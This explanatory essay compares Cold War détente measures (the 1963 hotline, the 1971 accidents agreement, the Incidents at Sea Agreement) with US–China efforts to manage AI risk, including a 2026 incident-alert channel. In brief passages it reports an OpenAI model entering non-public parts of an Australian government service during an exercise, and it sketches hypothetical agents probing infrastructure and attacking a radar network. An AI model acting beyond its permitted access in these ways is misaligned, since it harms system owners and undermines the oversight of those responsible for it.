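# Cold War détente precedents for managing AI competition

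## What was détente, and why is it invoked for AI?

Détente, French for "relaxation", was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union that was strongest from 1969 to 1979. The two governments kept arming and backing opposite sides in other countries' wars, but they agreed to cap some of their nuclear missiles, to keep their warships from colliding and to stay in regular contact. Since 2023, several officials and scholars have cited that decade as a model for the United States and China in their competition over artificial intelligence (AI).

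### From Cuba to Afghanistan

Accounts of détente usually begin with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The crisis opened the way to a first round of agreements, including the nuclear pacts of 1963 and 1968, which TheCollector's *5 Events That Characterized Cold War Détente* treats as forerunners of détente. Historians differ on when détente itself began. *Nixon's Foreign Policy*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, dates it to President Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, though others start with his inauguration in 1969.

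| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1963 | Washington and Moscow agree to set up a hotline |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty ends US and Soviet nuclear tests above ground |
| July 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, against the spread of nuclear weapons to more states |
| August 1968 | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia; plans for a summit collapse |
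| November 1969 | Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) begin |
| February 1972 | Nixon visits Beijing |
| May 1972 | Moscow summit: SALT I agreements, Incidents at Sea Agreement, Basic Principles of relations |
| June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War |
| August 1975 | Helsinki Accords, on European borders, human rights and notice of military exercises |
| June 1979 | President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sign SALT II |
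| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; Carter suspends most détente agreements and talks |

### What each side wanted

When Nixon took office, the United States had more than 500,000 military personnel in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range nuclear weapons during the war. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, gives the reasoning of the time in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*: when both countries were vulnerable to nuclear destruction, more weapons no longer added a matching amount of security. Nixon therefore sought agreements with Moscow, and he also wanted Soviet help in getting out of Vietnam. He used "linkage", under which Moscow would get what it wanted in areas such as trade only if it was reasonable about arms, Vietnam and the Middle East. According to the chapter *The New Balance in Asia*,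 he and Kissinger called the alternative "selective détente", which would have let the Soviet Union benefit in one area while making trouble in another.

Kissinger also expected détente to work gradually. In a September 1974 statement to the Senate, preserved by the Ford Library, he argued that a web of agreements would give the Soviet Union a stake in good relations that it would lose by returning to confrontation. He called détente "a continuing process, not a final condition" and said the policy could not rest on Soviet good intentions.

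Brezhnev's motives were more mixed. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Détente's Decline and Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979*, quotes the diary of a party official who thought peace was Brezhnev's "main life project", and shows how much Brezhnev cared about being treated as an equal. Radchenko (2024), in *Detente*, puts more weight on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in 1969, and Nixon's trip to Beijing convinced Brezhnev that he had to deal with Washington. He came to hope for something like joint Soviet–American management of the world. Money mattered too. Nelson (1995), in *The Making of Détente*, describes Soviet leaders realizing what unregulated hostility would cost them at home.

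Neither the American nor the Soviet government was trying to end the rivalry through détente. Three weeks before the Moscow summit of 1972, Nixon resumed the bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and mined its harbours, but Brezhnev still received him. After the summit Nixon asked for more strategic weapons. Brezhnev, visiting West Germany in 1973, refused to discuss the new medium-range missiles he was about to deploy. Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, describes the policy as resting on resistance to Soviet expansion and a willingness to negotiate on concrete issues. He was defending his own record, but Zubok, who studies the Soviet side, reaches much the same view, that both governments understood détente as "managed competition", a less dangerous way of carrying on the Cold War.

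### Four kinds of instrument

"Détente" covers four kinds of agreement that worked in quite different ways. *Crisis communication* lets leaders reach each other quickly in an emergency, and the standard example is the hotline, a dedicated, always open link between the two governments. *Rules of behaviour* set out how governments and their forces should act towards each other. They ranged from exact instructions for ships' captains to very broad promises, such as the Basic Principles. *Confidence-building measures* make a rival's conduct easier to read without changing its forces. For example, one side announces an exercise so that the other does not mistake it for the start of an attack. *Limits on weapons*, such as those of SALT, cap what each side may have, and they need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

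Writers classify these measures differently. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, counts dialogues and warning channels as confidence-building measures. The most important difference is probably how much security a government puts at risk. Installing a hotline doesn't reduce its military strength, but if it signs a cap on missiles, its security depends on the agreed limits.

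*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gives the classic account of the aims of such cooperation: to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for. The book uses "arms control" for every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies, so the term covers hotlines as well as treaties. It usually means only agreed limits on the number, type or use of weapons. The three aims can conflict. A force of a few exposed missiles is cheap, for example, but in a crisis it gives its owner a reason to fire first.

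### What the United States and China compete over

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. Computers run enormous quantities of text, images and code through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until the output is good enough to use. Training takes compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialised chips. The finished model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run, and some developers publish theirs as "open-weight" models. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, one model can write software for a bank and sort intelligence reports for an army.

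Private companies do most of this work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the American frontier developers, which build the most capable models. Chinese developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, estimates in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that the American companies are six months to a year ahead, but says China still believes it can overtake them. Both governments consider the outcome very important. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump said in September 2026, and China's current five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Some of the stakes are military, and Lonergan lists uses in intelligence analysis, target selection, command and control, and autonomous vehicles.

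Some dangers of AI threaten both the United States and China, whichever country leads. A military AI system could fail or do something its operators never intended. One side could misread what the other's systems are doing, and China warned of "strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 position paper on military AI. Third parties could misuse the technology. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, points out that a model that helps terrorists is dangerous whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. People could also lose control of advanced models altogether, a risk that leading American AI companies have raised.

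The two governments have begun to talk about this. In 2024 Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. (The American text refers to "super intelligence" incidents, using the administration's official term for AI since that month, which does not imply machines beyond human ability.) In Shenzhen in November the two leaders agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The September agreement does not slow either country's AI work, and Lonergan observes that it has no means of verification or enforcement. It belongs with the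 less demanding measures of détente, well short of SALT.

### Who proposes the comparison

Kissinger himself made the best-known case for learning from that era, in an article written with the political scientist Graham Allison and published a few weeks before his death. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" even as they raced to build weapons able to kill hundreds of millions of people. Neither wanted the bomb to spread to other states. Each could also be hit by a weapon stolen from the other or fired from the other's territory without authority, so they told each other how they guarded their arsenals. Kissinger and Allison think AI offers a similar but brief opening, because only the United States and China can train the most advanced models.

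Their proposal was fairly modest. Biden and Xi would talk privately, and each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would come later and might lead to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They dismissed calls to pause AI development, abolish it or put it under a global governing body, arguing that similar nuclear proposals had failed. No great power, they wrote, has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI.

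Their history extends well beyond détente, from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy to the 2010 New START treaty. They also concede three differences that would concern arms controllers. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear weapons. AI is digital, so there are no warheads to count, and its use is hard to observe. AI also develops too fast for the long negotiations that produced the nuclear treaties. Allison (2024) still called nuclear weapons the most recent analogous case.

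Others treat détente more as a general way of dealing with an adversary. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) describes the 1970s as "managed competition with guardrails" and recommends the same for Washington and Beijing, though AI is not its subject. In *How to stop a war between America and China*, Rachman reported that several US officials were thinking along these lines in 2023. He also reported that Beijing rejected the idea because it saw "guardrails" as a way of making American military operations near China permanent.

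Some proposals borrow less from détente. In The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposes a joint AI safety institute modeled on a scientific institute that the United States and the Soviet Union helped found in 1972, which did only non-secret research. He thinks the model would work because most research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals is already public. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) ask for even less in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*. They write that neither country is ready to slow down, but that the two still have plenty to talk about.

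### What the sceptics say

McGuire, who also worked on US–Russian arms control, thinks the United States and China will eventually need an agreement on AI but that one is very unlikely now. He argues that past agreements to limit strategic weapons came either between equals or after one side had decided it could not win. Neither condition holds for AI, because the United States leads and wants to keep its lead, and China has not given up the race. He recommends first convincing Beijing that it cannot catch up.

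A good deal of history supports this rule for limits on weapons, but it is a much weaker guide to the other instruments. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons. That lead was no obstacle because the hotline did not require either side to give anything up.

Another objection concerns American policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* doubts that Washington can enlist Beijing's help in stopping the spread of dangerous AI while also targeting China with controls. The technology itself also presents difficulties. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reports the view that AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology that comes out of civilian work. ChinaTalk's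 *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, written just after the Geneva meeting, adds that even the nuclear balance kept changing. New capabilities took about a decade to reach the battlefield in the Cold War, whereas AI developers produce them every few months. ChinaTalk calls it "absurd" to expect either country to hold back before progress levels off, but still sees some use in talks that make each side's work more visible to the other.

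Nuclear arms control is itself in poor shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system in a world with three leading nuclear powers. But the same project sees more promise in agreements on AI's role in nuclear forces than in agreements on most other nuclear or AI questions.

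### How to test the comparison

Examining the instruments of détente one at a time is more useful than judging whether détente as a whole fits AI, which is the approach in much of this argument. For each instrument, the questions are what problem it solved, what made it work, and whether AI meets those conditions.

SALT shows why the second question matters. It limited missile launchers, which satellites could photograph and analysts could count. A trained model is a file, which satellites cannot see. This is a serious problem for any treaty that caps AI models, but not for a hotline, which doesn't depend on counting anything.

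## How did the hotline work, and what would an AI incident channel need?

During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. A long letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to arrive in full, and two days later he announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Radio Moscow because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that a messenger collected the embassy's telegrams and the staff could only hope he would go straight to the Western Union office (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). On 20 June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

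### The 1963 link

The hotline was a set of teleprinters, not the famous red telephone. An operator typed a message at one end, and the machine at the other end printed it. Operators and translators staffed the American terminal, in the Pentagon, day and night. The main line was a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, was the backup, and the operators also used it for their own technical messages.

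Each government wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated, so Moscow sent Russian-alphabet machines to Washington and got Latin-alphabet ones in return. As a result, the sender's exact words arrived, and the translators worked for the people who had to act on the message.

The encryption required very little trust between the two governments, and neither had to show the other its secret cipher equipment. Each government punched paper tapes of random characters for its outgoing messages and sent copies to the other capital through its embassy. The sending machine combined each letter with a character from the tape, and the receiving machine reversed this with a matching tape. Operators used each tape only once. A message that decrypted into readable text had almost certainly come from someone who held the right tape.

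Crews at the two ends took turns testing the line every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and encyclopedias, and the Soviets sent Russian literature. The tests showed that the line worked and kept the crews in practice with each other, so that they would know what to do if a real message came.

The planners had good reasons to prefer writing, even though speech would have been faster. Leaders who share no language depend on live interpreters when they talk, and a wrong word or an angry tone could do harm in a crisis. A written message gives the recipient time to translate it carefully and consult advisers before answering, and both governments keep the same record of it.

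### What leaders used it for

The hotline's first serious test came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote that morning to urge a ceasefire. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled that the duty officer had to ring him to ask what to do with the message, because nobody had extended the line from the Pentagon to the White House. The 1963 memorandum obliged each government to deliver messages promptly to its own leader, but neither could test the other's connection between the terminal and the leader.

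Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most instructive is from 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. A US aircraft carrier sent planes towards the scene. The crews of Soviet ships shadowing the American fleet could have thought the United States was joining the war against Soviet-backed Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the planes were going only to investigate the attack, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo.

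The line carried threats as well. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson replied that Israel was accepting a ceasefire, and he moved the US fleet closer to Syria. In December 1979 Carter used the line to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Carter did not doubt that Brezhnev had sent the message, but he publicly called the explanation false.

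Ruhl lists both crises among those that leaders tried to calm through the hotline, but concedes that nobody can measure how much hotlines help. Most of the messages are secret, and we can't know what would have happened without the hotlines. The *Liberty* message is probably the best evidence that they help, because the danger it addressed was purely a misunderstanding.

### What to report: the agreements of 1971

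The cable crossed four other countries, and a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plough each cut it by accident. On 30 September 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through the American-led Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya satellites. The new circuits came into service only in 1978, when the cable became the backup.

On the day in 1971 that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite links to the hotline, they also signed what is usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement, which matters more for AI. The 1963 memorandum had created the hotline but didn't specify what either government had to send over it. The 1971 agreement listed events that each government had to report and made the hotline the main route for urgent reports. The right-hand column below sketches what a similar list for AI might contain.

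| Duty under the 1971 agreement | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Report an AI system that has entered or attacked the other side's military networks without orders |
| Report at once unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems | Report unexplained AI activity inside warning or nuclear command networks |
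| Give advance notice of missile launches beyond national territory towards the other side | Give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, as Ruhl suggests |

Governments had to report an event immediately only if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged that for itself. If a weapon was involved, its owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. The agreement had no inspections or penalties, but it listed in advance the events that both sides considered dangerous. The duty to report unidentified objects covered events that the reporting side did not understand, so it went further than a promise to admit one's own mistakes.

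### A lower-level version

A hotline between leaders is poorly suited to routine business. A president's office that handles every notice of a missile test will stop paying attention, and any message on a line reserved for emergencies raises the alarm. In September 1987, well after détente, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet government put its own in the defence ministry. The hotline remained available for leaders, while duty officers at the two centres exchanged notices in standard formats around the clock, at first mainly about missile launches and later about the weapons that new treaties covered.

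In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the link between the centres for a problem much closer to AI: questions about cyber incidents that seemed to threaten national security. The Obama administration reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the US election. An existing duty office could take on a new kind of incident fairly easily, but it had no special means of making a government admit its actions.

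### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China already have crisis lines. Ruhl lists a leaders' hotline from 1998 and a Direct Telephone Link between the two militaries from 2008. These lines have a much worse record than the US–Soviet link.

On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. After the collision, American diplomats and officers in Beijing called their Chinese contacts but got no useful answer for hours. The hotline between the two countries' leaders was almost three years old, but it did not speed up this first contact.

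In February 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China said it was a weather balloon, while the US said it was for spying. Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Its defense ministry later said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

On that explanation, a call is a favour that one government grants when the other has behaved well. Withholding it makes some sense as bargaining, since a refusal disadvantages the caller and shows displeasure. Gideon Rachman's reporting on Beijing's dislike of "guardrails" is consistent with this. If Chinese officials think that a reliable hotline makes American patrols near their coast safer and therefore more frequent, they have a reason to keep it unreliable.

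Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Junior officers have no authority to act on their own.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If silence is a form of pressure, better equipment won't help and only a change in Beijing's interests will. If officials stay silent because they have no instructions, the design of the channel matters. An official without instructions will avoid picking up a telephone because he would have to say something. A written message arrives whether or not anyone is ready to answer it, and a duty officer can confirm receipt without taking a position. On Freeman's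 account, the old teleprinter suits Beijing better than the telephone. Neither the 2001 nor the 2023 case settles which explanation is right, because in both China had a grievance and a decision to make.

Ruhl cites one case where a hotline between the US and China seems to have prevented a misunderstanding. In 2020, US officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the military link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. China wanted this reassurance, so Milley's counterpart had little reason to avoid the call.

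### From Ruhl's proposal to the September agreement

Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, proposed an AI hotline in June 2024, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. It could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones, and it would cover civilian as well as military systems. He also proposed an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modelled on the 1971 agreement.

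In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American autonomous craft loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that the craft's actions are unintended. In another, China wants American help within minutes after learning that an advanced model built by a laboratory in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure. Ruhl thought such a channel was politically feasible because experts in both countries had supported similar confidence-building measures. But he cited the balloon affair to warn that a line would achieve little unless both governments used it.

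The Geneva talks had no second round. The United States had sent mostly technical experts, while China had sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject. The US–Soviet hotline, by contrast, outlasted every change of leader in either country, helped by permanent equipment and crews.

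Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. On 20 September, four days before the two leaders met in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

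The agreement that followed is very short. The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the English text from China's State Council beside the American one. The two are almost identical, but the Chinese version has "AI" in place of "SI" and puts the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

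The difference in names is probably harmless. The word "incident" is the bigger difficulty, because neither text defines it.

Bessent explained the purpose more fully to an audience in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, but a warning line does not threaten that lead.

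### What the security experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had published more detailed ideas earlier in September. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that they worry an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked.

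Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's AI system did something strange, its government could explain over this line that it was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it or that the matter was "still under investigation", so that the other side would not assume an attack. Jiang also wanted explicit bans on AI deciding on its own to attack nuclear command systems, protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both militaries would use the term for the same practices.

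Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to begin an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. One reason is that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under someone else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to tell any of these from an ordered attack.

The hotline and the rule about human authority depend on each other. Jiang warned that one side's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A message that people have to write, translate and read is useless if the exchange of attacks is over before anyone has read it. Keeping humans in charge of starting attacks gives both governments time to use a hotline. Neither government has publicly endorsed the two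 researchers' proposals, although the Shenzhen understanding on human control has a similar aim.

### What is known by December 2026

Very little about the channel is public. Straight after the summit, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not show who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has described the equipment or made clear whether the channel would carry speech or text.

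It is also uncertain whether the November exchange took place. The Korea Times had taken the White House's deadline to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed military AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports Bessent's account of the results, mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

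Staffing matters because the two governments assign responsibility for AI differently. In China, AI is a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also deals with nuclear weapons and missiles. In the United States, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject, and the Treasury secretary negotiated the channel. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry announced in September that the countries would sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications. If an AI system disrupts a military network, an officer in either capital might not know which of the two lines to use.

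The lack of a threshold for sending alerts would cause trouble just as quickly. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If it had entered a Chinese health system instead, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to send an alert. The incident involved a foreign government's computers and an AI system acting outside its proper limits, but the damage appears to have been slight. A low threshold would fill the channel with such cases, while a high one would let each government keep quiet about nearly everything. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical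 fault for an attack.

The 1987 solution would help here. Duty officers could exchange minor cases in a standard form every week, and governments could keep the urgent line for a short list of dangerous ones. The routine traffic would also show, before a crisis, whether the other side answers. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though Chan expects distrust to hinder even those.

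### An agent in the radar network

Suppose the computers that carry data from China's coastal radars begin to fail one night. Something is changing passwords and deleting files, and it adapts when technicians block it. The technicians conclude that it is an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, taking many steps such as logging in to machines and running programs.

The Chinese technicians are the first to know about the incident, but they know only part of what is happening. They can see what the agent does and perhaps which rented servers it works from, but those servers are in a third country. Identifying the model doesn't help much either, since anyone with enough hardware could run an open-weight model, and a criminal could use a stolen account to run a closed American one. The agent might also belong to an American company whose test has gone wrong. In that case the company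 may notice before anyone in Beijing does, and Washington will hear about it only if the company reports it.

Someone then has to send a warning, and the September agreement does not specify who. According to EconoTimes, Bessent spoke of each government warning the other about incidents involving its own models. Nobody yet knows whose model this is, so a rule of that kind would not cover the case. The 1971 rule made interference with a warning system reportable whatever the cause, and a similar rule would apply here. Under it, the Chinese duty office would send a short written message giving the time of the first fault, the kind of system affected and the addresses of the servers, and asking whether the agent belongs to the other side and whether they can stop it. The message would omit which radars had failed and how the technicians had found the agent, because an attacker could use both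 facts. Some Chinese officers would object to sending anything, since a possible enemy would learn from the message that the attack is working.

The American duty office has to be sure that the message is real. A telephone call would be weak evidence now that software can imitate a voice, and an email could come from the agent itself. The 1963 method still works. The two governments exchange secret keys in person beforehand, keep the line off the public internet and test it every hour, and the receiving office confirms each message over a second route. These steps prove that the message came from the Chinese duty office, but not that its contents are true, as Carter found with Brezhnev's reply about Afghanistan.

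Washington almost certainly won't know the answer in the first hour, because it has to ask its military commands, its intelligence agencies and several companies. Jiang's category of "still under investigation" is valuable because it lets the duty officer reply at once without guessing, and silence would look much worse. If Beijing were the one being asked and Freeman is right about the Chinese system, agreed wording that officers could send without asking their leaders might be the most important part of the design.

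A bare denial from Washington should do little to persuade Beijing, because a guilty government would send one too. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that Washington ordered the attack. If innocent and guilty governments would both deny it nine times out of ten, a denial leaves the odds even. Now suppose that Washington traces the agent to an American company and sends commands that shut it down. If an innocent government would do this eight times out of ten and a guilty one only twice, the chance that the attack was deliberate drops from 50 to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general a message is more persuasive the less likely a liar would be to send it. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was credible because Soviet ships could watch where the planes went.

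Sending the commands amounts to admitting that the agent was American. Washington would be more willing to do that if the two governments had agreed beforehand that reporting an accident promptly would not count as confessing to an attack.

Beijing must also decide how long it can safely wait. If its forces see no ships or aircraft moving towards the coast, waiting an hour adds little risk and may prevent a disastrous mistake. If a fleet is approaching while the radars are down, even a truthful message may not reassure Beijing, because a government that had disabled the radars deliberately would also want it to wait. The channel therefore works best when other evidence already suggests that no attack is coming.

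Sharing information would be easier if the agent belonged to neither government, as in Ruhl's scenario of the laboratory in a third country, because both governments would want it stopped and neither would have any wrongdoing to admit. American agencies might recognise the agent from an earlier intrusion, while the Chinese technicians would have recent records of its behaviour.

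## Why did the Incidents at Sea Agreement work, and could similar rules govern autonomous systems?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet captains and pilots should behave when they met, so that fewer encounters would lead to incidents. A hotline is useful after an incident has happened.

### Collisions and close passes

Throughout the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft trailed each other to gather intelligence and to show resolve. Pilots flew low over ships. Captains aimed weapons at each other in mock attacks, shone searchlights onto the other ship's bridge and deliberately bumped the other ship, a tactic called "shouldering". *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two of the worst cases. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was keeping them away from an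 aircraft carrier during flight operations. In the Norwegian Sea, on 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* and crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

Neither side meant to start a war in these encounters, but a threatened crew could not be sure of that. A captain with a bomber flying straight at his ship had perhaps a minute to decide whether to fire, too little time to consult his government.

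The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. The Soviet side wanted each navy to keep a fixed distance from the other's ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, and the agreement only requires ships to stay "well clear". A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but it would have limited how closely either navy could watch the other. John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov of the Soviet Navy signed the agreement on 25 May 1972.

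### What the agreement required

Article II required captains to observe the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, which govern right of way, lights and sound signals. The two navies therefore started from rules that every officer already knew.

Article III applied those rules to warships that meet at close quarters:

- A ship near the other side's formation, a group of warships moving together, must not hinder its movements. Formations must not manoeuvre in recognised shipping lanes.
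- A ship must keep well clear of vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A carrier launching planes has to hold a steady course, so it can't easily dodge.
- A ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision, and must not "embarrass" the ship it is watching, which in seamen's language means hampering its movement.
- No ship may simulate an attack on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
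- Ships in sight of each other must use recognised signals, including signals to warn that submarines are exercising nearby.

Article IV required pilots to take the greatest care when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. It banned mock attacks, aerobatics over ships and dropping dangerous objects near them. Article VI required each side to announce anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead, through the usual public notices to sailors and pilots.

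When an incident happened, the two navies exchanged information through the naval attachés stationed at their embassies. Delegations also met once a year to review the agreement. The first review produced a protocol, signed in Washington on 22 May 1973, that extended the ban on mock attacks to cover non-military ships.

Under the agreement, both navies could still spy on each other by following, photographing and listening, and the rules covered only how they did it. The agreement also did not limit the number of ships, their weapons or their destinations, so neither navy gave up anything it would need in a war.

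### How far incidents fell

Writers usually cite a fall from about 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes these numbers from Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and does not say what counted as an incident. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in those two years, so the agreement can't be credited with the whole drop.

The agreement faced a harder test during the October 1973 war in the Middle East, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. The 1980s are more informative because détente had collapsed by then, so the old habits should have returned if good relations alone had kept the ships apart. John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the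 1960s and early 1970s".

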